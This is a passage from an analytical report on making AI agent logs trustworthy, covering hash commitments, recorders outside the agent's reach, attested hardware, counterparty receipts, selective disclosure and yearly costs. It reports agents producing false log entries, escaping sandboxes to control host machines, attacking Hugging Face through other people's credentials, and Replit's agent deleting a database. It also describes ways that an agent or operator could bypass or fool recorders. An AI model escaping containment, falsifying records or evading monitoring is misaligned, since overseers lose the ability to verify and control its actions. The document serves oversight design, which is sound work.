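| Too much material to read | No help | No help | Monitoring during the run, and better search |

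Commitments would have helped most clearly with redaction. If OpenAI had committed to every transcript as its agents worked, METR would not have needed OpenAI's assurance that the files were unaltered. OpenAI could still have redacted the published report for legitimate reasons, because the commitments would apply to the files METR read, not the report.

The benefit for completeness is smaller. METR already knew that resets had removed some activity. A witness with an up-to-date count could have replaced METR's estimate of "a bit over 90%" with an exact number of missing entries for each transcript, but a hash cannot restore a lost entry.

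The agents started the message board in part of a server's storage for software packages, and OpenAI did not know at the time that it was a record worth protecting. To protect it, OpenAI would have had to commit to the contents of the whole server at regular intervals. The copy OpenAI made on 20 July had about 20 million files and directories in that one part of the storage. Hashing them all is feasible, but few operators would do it for a package store.

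A blockchain has only a small advantage over a witness in this case. METR did not agree to investigate until 29 July, so nobody could have agreed on a witness with METR before then. But METR accepted the transcripts without any commitment, so it would probably have accepted any respectable witness.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

The obvious remedy for false entries is to have a component separate from the agent record each tool call directly and sign the entry with a key the agent cannot use. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force set out similar conditions for a component that controls access to data: nobody can tamper with it, every request must go through it, and it is small enough to check thoroughly.

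For an agent, the difficulty is that the safest places to record are not the ones with the best view.

| Where the recorder runs | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's sandbox | Commands, files and results in full | Anything the agent hides after taking over the sandbox |
| On the server that runs the model | Every request the model makes and every result it receives | Whether the reported command really ran |
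| On the machine that hosts the sandbox | Programs that start, files they open, network connections | Why the agent acted; anything after the host itself is compromised |
| At a network gateway | Destinations, times and amounts of data | The contents of encrypted traffic, and anything that stays inside the sandbox |

Nobody found that an old entry in OpenAI's transcripts had been changed. Some entries were false because the results they recorded came from machines that agents could tamper with. Signing each entry would not have helped, because the recorder would have signed the false results too.

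Comparing two of these records could show that one is wrong or incomplete. For example, the model server might record a command that reads a file, while the host records a program that contacts an outside website. The comparison is rarely this simple, because one command can start hundreds of programs and computers also do a lot in the background. It would probably work best for a short list of important actions, such as payments, deletions and connections to new addresses.

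The second recorder also has to withstand an agent that escapes its sandbox. OpenAI reports that one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July, and that agents gained control of an underlying machine on 19 July. If the recorder ran on the same machine, only the entries it had already sent elsewhere would be safe. Schneier and Kelsey accepted this limit in 1998. OpenAI's plans since the attack include monitoring on host machines and several independent controls, so that taking over one component does not disable the rest.

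Even a perfectly isolated recorder protects the log only from the agent, because the operator still runs the recorder and holds its key. The same is true of the gateway that Sharif recommends.

### Attested recorders

Hardware attestation addresses part of that problem by letting an outsider check which software firm A's recorder runs. Some processors can run a program in a protected area whose memory even the machine's administrator cannot normally read or change. Attestation then works as follows:

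1. The processor hashes the recorder's code as it loads it.
2. The recorder creates a signing key inside the protected area, and the private half never leaves.
3. Firm B sends a new random number, so that firm A cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The processor signs a statement with the code's hash, the recorder's public key and the random number. It uses a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
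5. Firm B checks the signature and compares the code's hash with the hash of a published recorder that it has inspected.

Firm B can then accept log entries signed with that recorder's key as the output of the published code. Firm A could not secretly install a version that turns refusals into approvals, because its hash would be different. Firm B inspected nothing before the chairs were ordered, so in practice firm A would have to save these statements, preferably with a random number chosen by a witness, for firm B to check later.

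An attested recorder will still sign a false approval if firm A's approval screen sends it one, and firm A could let its agent place some orders through a route that bypasses the recorder. To prevent this bypass, the tools would have to refuse any request the recorder hasn't signed. A payment system could do this fairly easily, but an agent with a general-purpose computer has too many ways to act for all of them to require a signature.

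Attestation also depends on the machine's owner being unable to extract the chip's keys. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel servers using equipment that cost under $1,000 and was attached to the memory. Someone with such a key can produce valid statements for a recorder that isn't running. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an operator has but an agent doesn't. Attestation is therefore stronger against a misbehaving agent than against a dishonest firm A, although it still makes cheating considerably harder for the firm. Renting the machine from a cloud provider would help, as long as the provider doesn't cooperate with firm A.

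### Receipts from the other party

The other party to an action can record it independently. In the chair purchase, firm B could sign a receipt for the order and the bank could sign one for the payment, as services do in Sello. The log and the receipts then need a common identifier, such as an order number, so that someone can match them.

| In firm A's log | Among the receipts | Possible explanation |
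|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, and they match | The action took place as recorded, unless both parties are lying |
| Yes | Yes, but they differ | One record is wrong |
| Yes | No | A false entry, a failed request or a lost receipt |
| No | Yes | A missing entry, a false receipt or someone else using firm A's account |

The last row makes receipts particularly valuable, because they can reveal an action that firm A's recorder never saw. METR did much the same when it traced messages from the board back to the transcripts. An auditor can do this with a sample. If a fraction p of the actions with receipts is missing from the log, the chance that a random sample of n receipts includes none of the missing ones is:

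(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the entries are missing from the log, an auditor who checks a sample of 100 receipts will fail to detect this less than 1% of the time. If 1% are missing, the auditor will fail 37% of the time with the same sample size, and needs about 300 receipts to reduce this to 5%.

An auditor can also use two records to estimate roughly how many actions are missing from both. Suppose firm A's log has 900 orders, its suppliers have receipts for 800, and 720 appear in both. The log then contains 90% of the orders with receipts. If it also contains 90% of the orders without receipts, the total is 1,000. The two records together contain 980 different orders, so about 20 are in neither. This estimate fails if orders missing from one record are more likely to be missing from the other. For example, an agent that deliberately avoided the recorder would probably also avoid suppliers that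 issue receipts.

Receipts cannot cover events that have no other party, such as the manager's approval. They also may not identify an attacker. When agents attacked Hugging Face, the company recorded thousands of their actions but could not tell from the record whose agents they were, because they used other people's credentials and worked through outside machines. A receipt would have named the wrong account. The agents also took control of some of Hugging Face's servers, and an attacker who controls a server could make it issue false receipts. Receipts are therefore much more useful in a dispute between two identified firms than in an attack by a stranger.

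### A test with known answers

No published test shows how well these remedies work. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested tampering by changing entries after the recorder had written them, so they did not measure whether the original entries were true. METR examined actual false entries but had no complete and trusted record of the same events to compare with the transcripts, so its 7% figure may be too low.

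A better test would start with an environment in which the testers know everything that happened. They could run agents on simulated machines, store a complete recording outside the simulation, and give the agents ordinary tasks along with a reason to hide some of their actions. They would also plant false and missing entries of their own, in case the agents produced too few. Separate teams of investigators, who don't know the answers, would receive different evidence from the same runs:

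- the operator's ordinary log
- the same log with a hash chain and regular anchors
- a log from a recorder outside the agents' reach
- that log together with receipts from the services the agents used

The testers would compare how many false and missing entries each team found, how many true entries it wrongly rejected, and how much the reading cost. If a team found all 300 planted false entries of one kind, that would be good evidence that it misses fewer than 1% of that kind.

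The first two teams should do about equally well, because anchoring adds no information about whether an entry was true. If the second team did much better, that would count against the argument made here. If the third team found nearly all the false entries, that would lend considerable support to the view that operators' own logs are enough when the operator is honest and only the agent is suspect. If it missed many, even compulsory logging would help investigators much less than its supporters expect.

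In a second round, the operator should be the one who cheats, with full control of its machines and a reason to hide one bad session. The outside recorder would then probably lose most of its value unless it was attested, and the receipts would matter more. The testers would have to repeat both rounds with newer models, because those might fool a recorder that today's agents cannot.

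## What is lost when recording or commitment is optional

Even if a recorder never writes a false entry, firm A can still decide which sessions anyone else sees. The firm chooses separately whether to keep a session's content and whether to commit to its hash, though arguments about optional logging often merge the two choices. It can keep a full log and commit to nothing, as most operators do today, or commit to a log and delete the text two weeks later. The privacy objections apply mainly to keeping the content, because a salted hash reveals almost nothing about the session.

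Other parties control part of each choice.

| Party | Choice over content | Choice over commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Whether to store prompts and answers | Whether to sign a receipt for each exchange |
| Operator | What to log and when to delete it | Which sessions to commit to, when, and under which account |
| User | Whether to use a private mode or delete a session | Usually none, though a user could ask for a copy of the hash |
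| Counterparty, such as firm B | Whether to keep its own messages | Whether to refuse an order that comes without a hash |

A user who turns on a private mode does so before knowing how the session will go, while Firm A can choose after seeing how it went, so its choices can damage the evidence much more.

### Committing after the outcome is known

Suppose firm A's agents run 1,000 sessions in a month and 20 go wrong. Firm A checks the results and commits only to the 980 good sessions. The hashes are all valid and the entries are all true. An auditor who reads a random 300 of the committed sessions and finds no failures could normally conclude, with more than 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of sessions had failed. The true figure is 2%, and the auditor would not discover this even by reading all 980. If firm A had committed to all 1,000 sessions, a random sample of 300 would have had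 less than a one in a thousand chance of missing every failure.

The timing of firm A's choice of which sessions to commit to distorts the auditor's estimate more than the number of missing sessions does. If a lottery had picked 700 sessions before they began and firm A had committed only to those, about 14 would have been failures, and the auditor's estimate would have been roughly right.

A vendor can use the same trick in its advertising. If an agent completes a difficult task half the time, the chance of at least one success in five runs is:

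1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

The vendor can commit to the successful run and show customers a genuine, tamper-evident record of it.

### Committing to several versions

Firm A can also commit to more than one version of the same session. At the layer-2 prices that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, an anchor costs about 0.23 cents. Firm A could anchor two logs of the chair purchase, one showing an approval and the other a refusal, for less than half a cent. If ten yes-or-no facts might matter later, 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions would cover every combination and cost about $2.35.

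Firm A can pay less by putting all 1,024 versions in one Merkle tree and anchoring only the root. When a dispute starts, it discloses the version that suits it, with a proof of ten hashes. The proof is valid and doesn't reveal what the other 1,023 versions contain. Higher anchoring fees would therefore do little to stop this cheating.

### Committing at the start and numbering every session

Firm A could rule out most of these tricks by committing to each session before anyone knows how it will end. Medical journals adopted a similar remedy in 2005, when they began to require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. For an agent, it could work as follows:

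1. Before the first tool call, the recorder takes the next number in a single sequence that covers all of firm A's sessions. It hashes the number with a salt, the instruction, the agent's version, and a note of whether the user wants the content kept private.
2. It sends the number and the hash to a witness or a blockchain.
3. The agent puts the session number in every message to an outside party, including the order to firm B.
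4. When the session ends, or at a fixed deadline, the recorder commits to the final hash and the entry count under the same number.

In the example, outsiders would see 1,000 starts but only 980 endings. They could identify the other 20 sessions and ask about them, though they would not know what had happened in them.

The session number in the order also helps prevent duplicates. If firm A opens sessions 501 and 502 for the same purchase so it can choose between them later, firm B already has a message with the number 501. To prevent firm A from hiding several versions, the format has to give each session number one fixed place in the Merkle tree, and firm B has to check that the proof leads there.

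These checks depend on firm A using a single declared identity. The rule that the first anchor counts works only within one account, so firm A could open a second, undeclared account and run its riskiest sessions there. Firm B can protect itself by rejecting any order that doesn't come from the declared account, but a session that involves no outside party has no such check.

Someone also has to look for gaps in the records. Brömme suggests a monitoring component that regularly checks that stored records still match their anchors, that the sequence is complete, and that the expected events are there. The component would anchor its own reports too, so an auditor could later see when the checks took place. He adds that an independent source must define which events to expect. The model's vendor could help, since it has to measure usage for billing even if it stores no text. If firm A reported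 1,000 sessions but its bill suggested several times as much use, there would be good reason to investigate.

Even with all these measures, some cheating would go unnoticed. The recorder could still leave individual events out of a session. Firm A could also end the 20 bad sessions with false logs, or try each task on a private copy of its systems and register only the second run. A trial run could improve a demonstration, but it would not hide a bad purchase, because firm B would have a record of any real order.

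### When buyers treat silence as bad news

A well-known result in economics suggests that operators might disclose their records even if no rule required it, because buyers would assume the worst of those that didn't. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller can't lie about the number but can be as vague as he likes. A seller with seven apples would get a better price by saying "at least seven" than "at least six". So a buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, and a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. Under these assumptions, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

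Similar reasoning could lead vendors in a market for agents to publish their records one after another. Suppose five vendors have failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and buyers know these rates but not which vendor has which. If none of them publishes, buyers expect the average rate, 3%, from each, so the two best vendors gain by publishing. Buyers then expect 4% from the remaining three, so the vendor at 3% has a reason to publish too. The average for the last two is 4.5%, so the vendor at 4% also publishes, and buyers can work out that the remaining vendor's rate is 5%.

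Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who can withhold data but not misreport it. Let θ be the product's quality, x the salesman's data and r(x) his report. E[θ | x] is the quality that a buyer would expect after seeing all the data. The salesman could always show everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x

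A rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so both sides have the same average, E[θ], over all possible data. If the left side were ever larger, its average would be larger too. The two sides must therefore be equal, so the report leaves out nothing relevant to the buyer's decision.

The proof assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An anchor lets a buyer check that a disclosed log is the original, but an operator with unnumbered sessions cannot prove that it has disclosed all of them.

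Milgrom also analyses a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N observations. The salesman shows the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one shown. An auditor who has time to read only 50 sessions is in a similar position if firm A picks them. Fifty clean sessions out of 1,000 would show only that at least 50 went well, and the auditor has to know that there were 1,000 to reason this way. Milgrom mentions the case in which nobody can verify N but does not analyse it. Auditors face that problem when an agent's sessions are not numbered.

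### Missing records with an innocent explanation

The argument also assumes that the buyer knows the seller has something to disclose. Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), and Jung and Kwon (1988) showed that full disclosure can break down without this assumption, as Kolb and Zhou recount in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026). A seller with bad evidence can keep quiet and pass for one with no evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a product test that is sometimes inconclusive. A seller whose test shows low quality says nothing, and the buyer can't tell him from one whose test was inconclusive.

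A privacy option for users creates the same uncertainty about agent logs. Let f be the share of sessions that fail and u the share for which users choose privacy. If these choices have nothing to do with failure, and firm A also withholds every failed session that users did not make private, the chance that a missing session was a failure is:

f ÷ (u + (1 − u)f)

With f at 2% and no privacy option, every missing session is a failure. If 5% of users choose privacy, the chance that a missing session is a failure falls to 29%, and if 30% do, it falls to 6.4%. At 30%, 314 of the 1,000 sessions are missing, of which 300 are private by the user's choice and 14 are failures that firm A has hidden. An outsider who expected about 300 private sessions would have no reason to find 314 suspicious, because the number would normally vary by about 14 from month to month.

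Recording the user's choice in the commitment at the start of each session would solve much of this. Everyone could then see that 300 sessions were marked private before they began, and firm A would have to account for the other 700. If 14 of those were missing, readers could reasonably assume the worst about them. Firm A might still steer its riskiest tasks into private mode, or people who intend to misuse an agent might choose it more often.

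Buyers also need to be sceptical enough when information is withheld, and experiments suggest that many are not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants who could choose whether to disclose information to others disclosed the favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. A company that buys one agent every few years gets little such feedback.

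*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that makers of good food products tend to disclose nutrition information voluntarily, while makers of bad ones often do not. It also warns that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report safety risks. A vendor that published only its best session logs would be similarly selective.

Dated commitments can still improve voluntary disclosure. In Kolb and Zhou's model, a sender receives one piece of evidence, at a random time, about a state that switches between good and bad. With timestamps, the sender discloses good evidence immediately but delays bad evidence until it is so old that disclosing it no longer lowers the receiver's opinion of the current state. Without timestamps, the sender may hold back good evidence and present it as new later. An anchor would stop a vendor from passing off last year's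 clean log as this month's, but the vendor could still withhold a bad session until it had fixed the agent. The model is only a rough guide, because its sender has one piece of evidence and an operator has thousands of sessions.

### How browsers made Certificate Transparency compulsory

Website certificates show how voluntary disclosure can become general when someone penalises those who don't disclose. In 2013, when Google's engineers specified Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities had no obligation to use the public logs. Browsers then began to require logging for a certificate to be trusted, one group of certificates at a time. The first three dates below come from Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*, Apple's from DigiCert, and the last from Keeler (2025), *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*.

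| Date | Browser | Certificates that had to be in a log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2015 | Chrome | Extended Validation certificates, for which the authority checks the owner's legal identity |
| 1 June 2016 | Chrome | All new certificates from Symantec |
| After 30 April 2018 | Chrome | All new publicly trusted certificates |
| 15 October 2018 | Apple's | All publicly trusted certificates |
| 4 February 2025 | Firefox 135, on desktops | Certificates from the authorities that Mozilla trusts |

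At first, an unlogged Extended Validation certificate lost its special status, but visitors saw no warning. Chrome was stricter with Symantec, which had issued the false certificate for google.com, and rejected its new certificates if they were not properly logged.

Chrome's developers announced in October 2016 that they wanted every new certificate to be logged. They later delayed the requirement, saying this would give other browsers better support. The SSL Store's *Just Kidding* describes the delay as a one-year reprieve and adds that the rule was not enforced for most users until Chrome 68 in July 2018. DigiCert began logging all its new public certificates before the deadline, on 1 February 2018.

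According to Google Chrome, virtually all publicly trusted certificate authorities now log certificates by default, so website owners normally don't have to do anything. Ristić (2021) points out in *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge After Apple's Update* that authorities still have no technical obligation to publish their certificates, but do so because browsers would otherwise reject them.

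A common complaint was that logging exposed private host names. A certificate lists the names it covers, so a company that obtained one for a server called "payroll-test" also told the public that the server existed. A company can avoid this with a certificate that covers all names under its domain without listing them. Chrome also lets an organisation keep a certificate out of the logs, but then only the organisation's own members will trust it. The operator of an agent log could avoid the problem by publishing a salted hash and keeping the names private.

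Agents are also harder to police than certificates because many agent sessions involve no outside party that could check them. A certificate is useful only when a website shows it to a browser, so the browser can check every certificate when it is used. A payment company could similarly refuse an agent's payment that came without a session number. But when an agent deletes its own operator's files, nobody outside the operator's firm has a chance to refuse the action.

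### Four possible defaults

The table compares four defaults for an operator such as firm A. The costs are for 100,000 sessions a year, at the prices listed after the table.

| Default | Evidence in a dispute | Privacy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, unless the operator chooses otherwise | Whatever the operator kept; a missing session could be private or bad | Best, if operators really do keep little | $0 |
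| Commitment for every session, with content kept privately | The number of sessions, and proof that a disclosed log is the original; the content itself may be missing | Good; outsiders see only hashes, numbers and times, and the holder can delete the text | About $5,500 |
| Full records for high-risk actions only | Strong for actions on the list, and none for the rest | Mixed; fewer people are affected, but the records are often the most sensitive ones | About $6,300 |
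| Full records for every session | Strongest, if someone reads them | Worst; a thief or a court could obtain everything | About $80,500 |

The second default appears to suit most ordinary agents. It removes the easiest way to commit selectively and leaves users some control over the text. But whoever holds the content may lose it or refuse to produce it.

The weakness of recording only high-risk actions is that someone has to classify a session before it goes wrong. The session in which Replit's agent deleted a database began as ordinary programming. An operator could reduce this problem by holding every log for a few days and keeping the full log of any session that included a high-risk action.

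### A yearly budget

Each session in the budget has 100 events of 10,000 bytes each, so the operator records ten million events, or 100 gigabytes, a year. The time to write an event and the price of an anchor come from Bindschaedler and colleagues. The speed of human reading, one action a minute, is the one Help Net Security used to estimate that a person would need twelve days without a break to read the 17,600 actions from the Hugging Face attack. The other figures are round assumptions:

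- Writing takes 48 microseconds an event, at $0.05 per hour of processor time.
- Storage costs $0.023 per gigabyte a month, and the operator keeps each record for a year.
- Each session has two anchors, one at the start and one at the end, at 0.23 cents each.
- An AI model reads at $3 per million tokens, with four bytes to a token, which comes to $0.75 a session.
- A person reads at $60 an hour, which comes to $100 a session.
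- Fifty sessions a year lead to a dispute, and a person reads the log of each one if it exists.
- High-risk actions occur in 5% of sessions and cause half of the disputes.

Under the third and fourth defaults, an AI model also reads every full record.

| Cost per year | Nothing | Commitment for all, private content | Full records, high-risk only | Full records for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $0 | Under $0.01 | Under $0.01 | Under $0.01 |
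| Storing | $0 | $28 | $1 | $28 |
| Anchoring | $0 | $459 | $23 | $459 |
| Reading by AI | $0 | $0 | $3,750 | $75,000 |
| Reading by people | $0 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Total | $0 | $5,487 | $6,274 | $80,487 |

Reading is by far the largest cost, and its estimate may be too low. METR spent about 400 times as much per transcript, though its transcripts were longer and its questions harder. The budget also omits the staff time needed to set up and test the recorder. The first column shows no cost only because it omits what firm A might lose in a dispute without a record.

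Anchoring stays cheap only while fees are low. At the highest main-chain price reported in November, the same 200,000 anchors would cost about $258,000. An operator could instead send its start commitments to a witness and anchor once an hour, which would cost about $11,300 a year at that price.

The second default also allows a cheaper estimate of the failure rate. For $3,750, the amount spent on AI reading under the third default, a model could read a random sample of 5,000 sessions from the whole year. If the model recognised every failure and the true rate was 2%, its estimate would usually fall between 1.6% and 2.4%. Firm A would need a legal basis for opening those private logs, and an outsider should choose the sample. The third default can't provide this estimate because it keeps nothing from 95% of the sessions.

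### Evidence that would decide between them

The choice between these defaults depends partly on whether failures are more common in private sessions, which nobody has yet measured well. Suppliers and customers could report complaints by session number, without seeing the logs, and a researcher could compare private sessions with the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between complaint rates of 2% and 4%, the researcher would need about 1,150 sessions of each kind. If the rates were similar, letting users choose privacy would do little harm to the evidence. A much higher rate in private sessions would suggest that operators or users were hiding failures there, and would strengthen the case for compulsory records.

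A trial of the second default could count how often the holder of the content produced it in a dispute. If operators produced a matching log in 48 of 50 disputes, a law requiring them to keep everything would add little. If they had lost or deleted the log in 20 of the 50, commitments without a duty to keep the content would not be enough.

A regulator could assess the third default by calculating, from incident reports, the share of serious incidents that began in sessions nobody had classified as high-risk. If that share were a third or more, recording only the high-risk actions would miss too much.

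Keeping full records for everyone is worth the cost only if reading them uncovers failures that nobody has complained about. At a failure rate of 2%, 100,000 sessions contain 2,000 failures. An AI reader that found all of them would cost about $38 per failure found, and one that found a tenth of them would cost $375. Those prices could be worth paying to catch a wrongly deleted database, but not to catch a duplicate order of office chairs.
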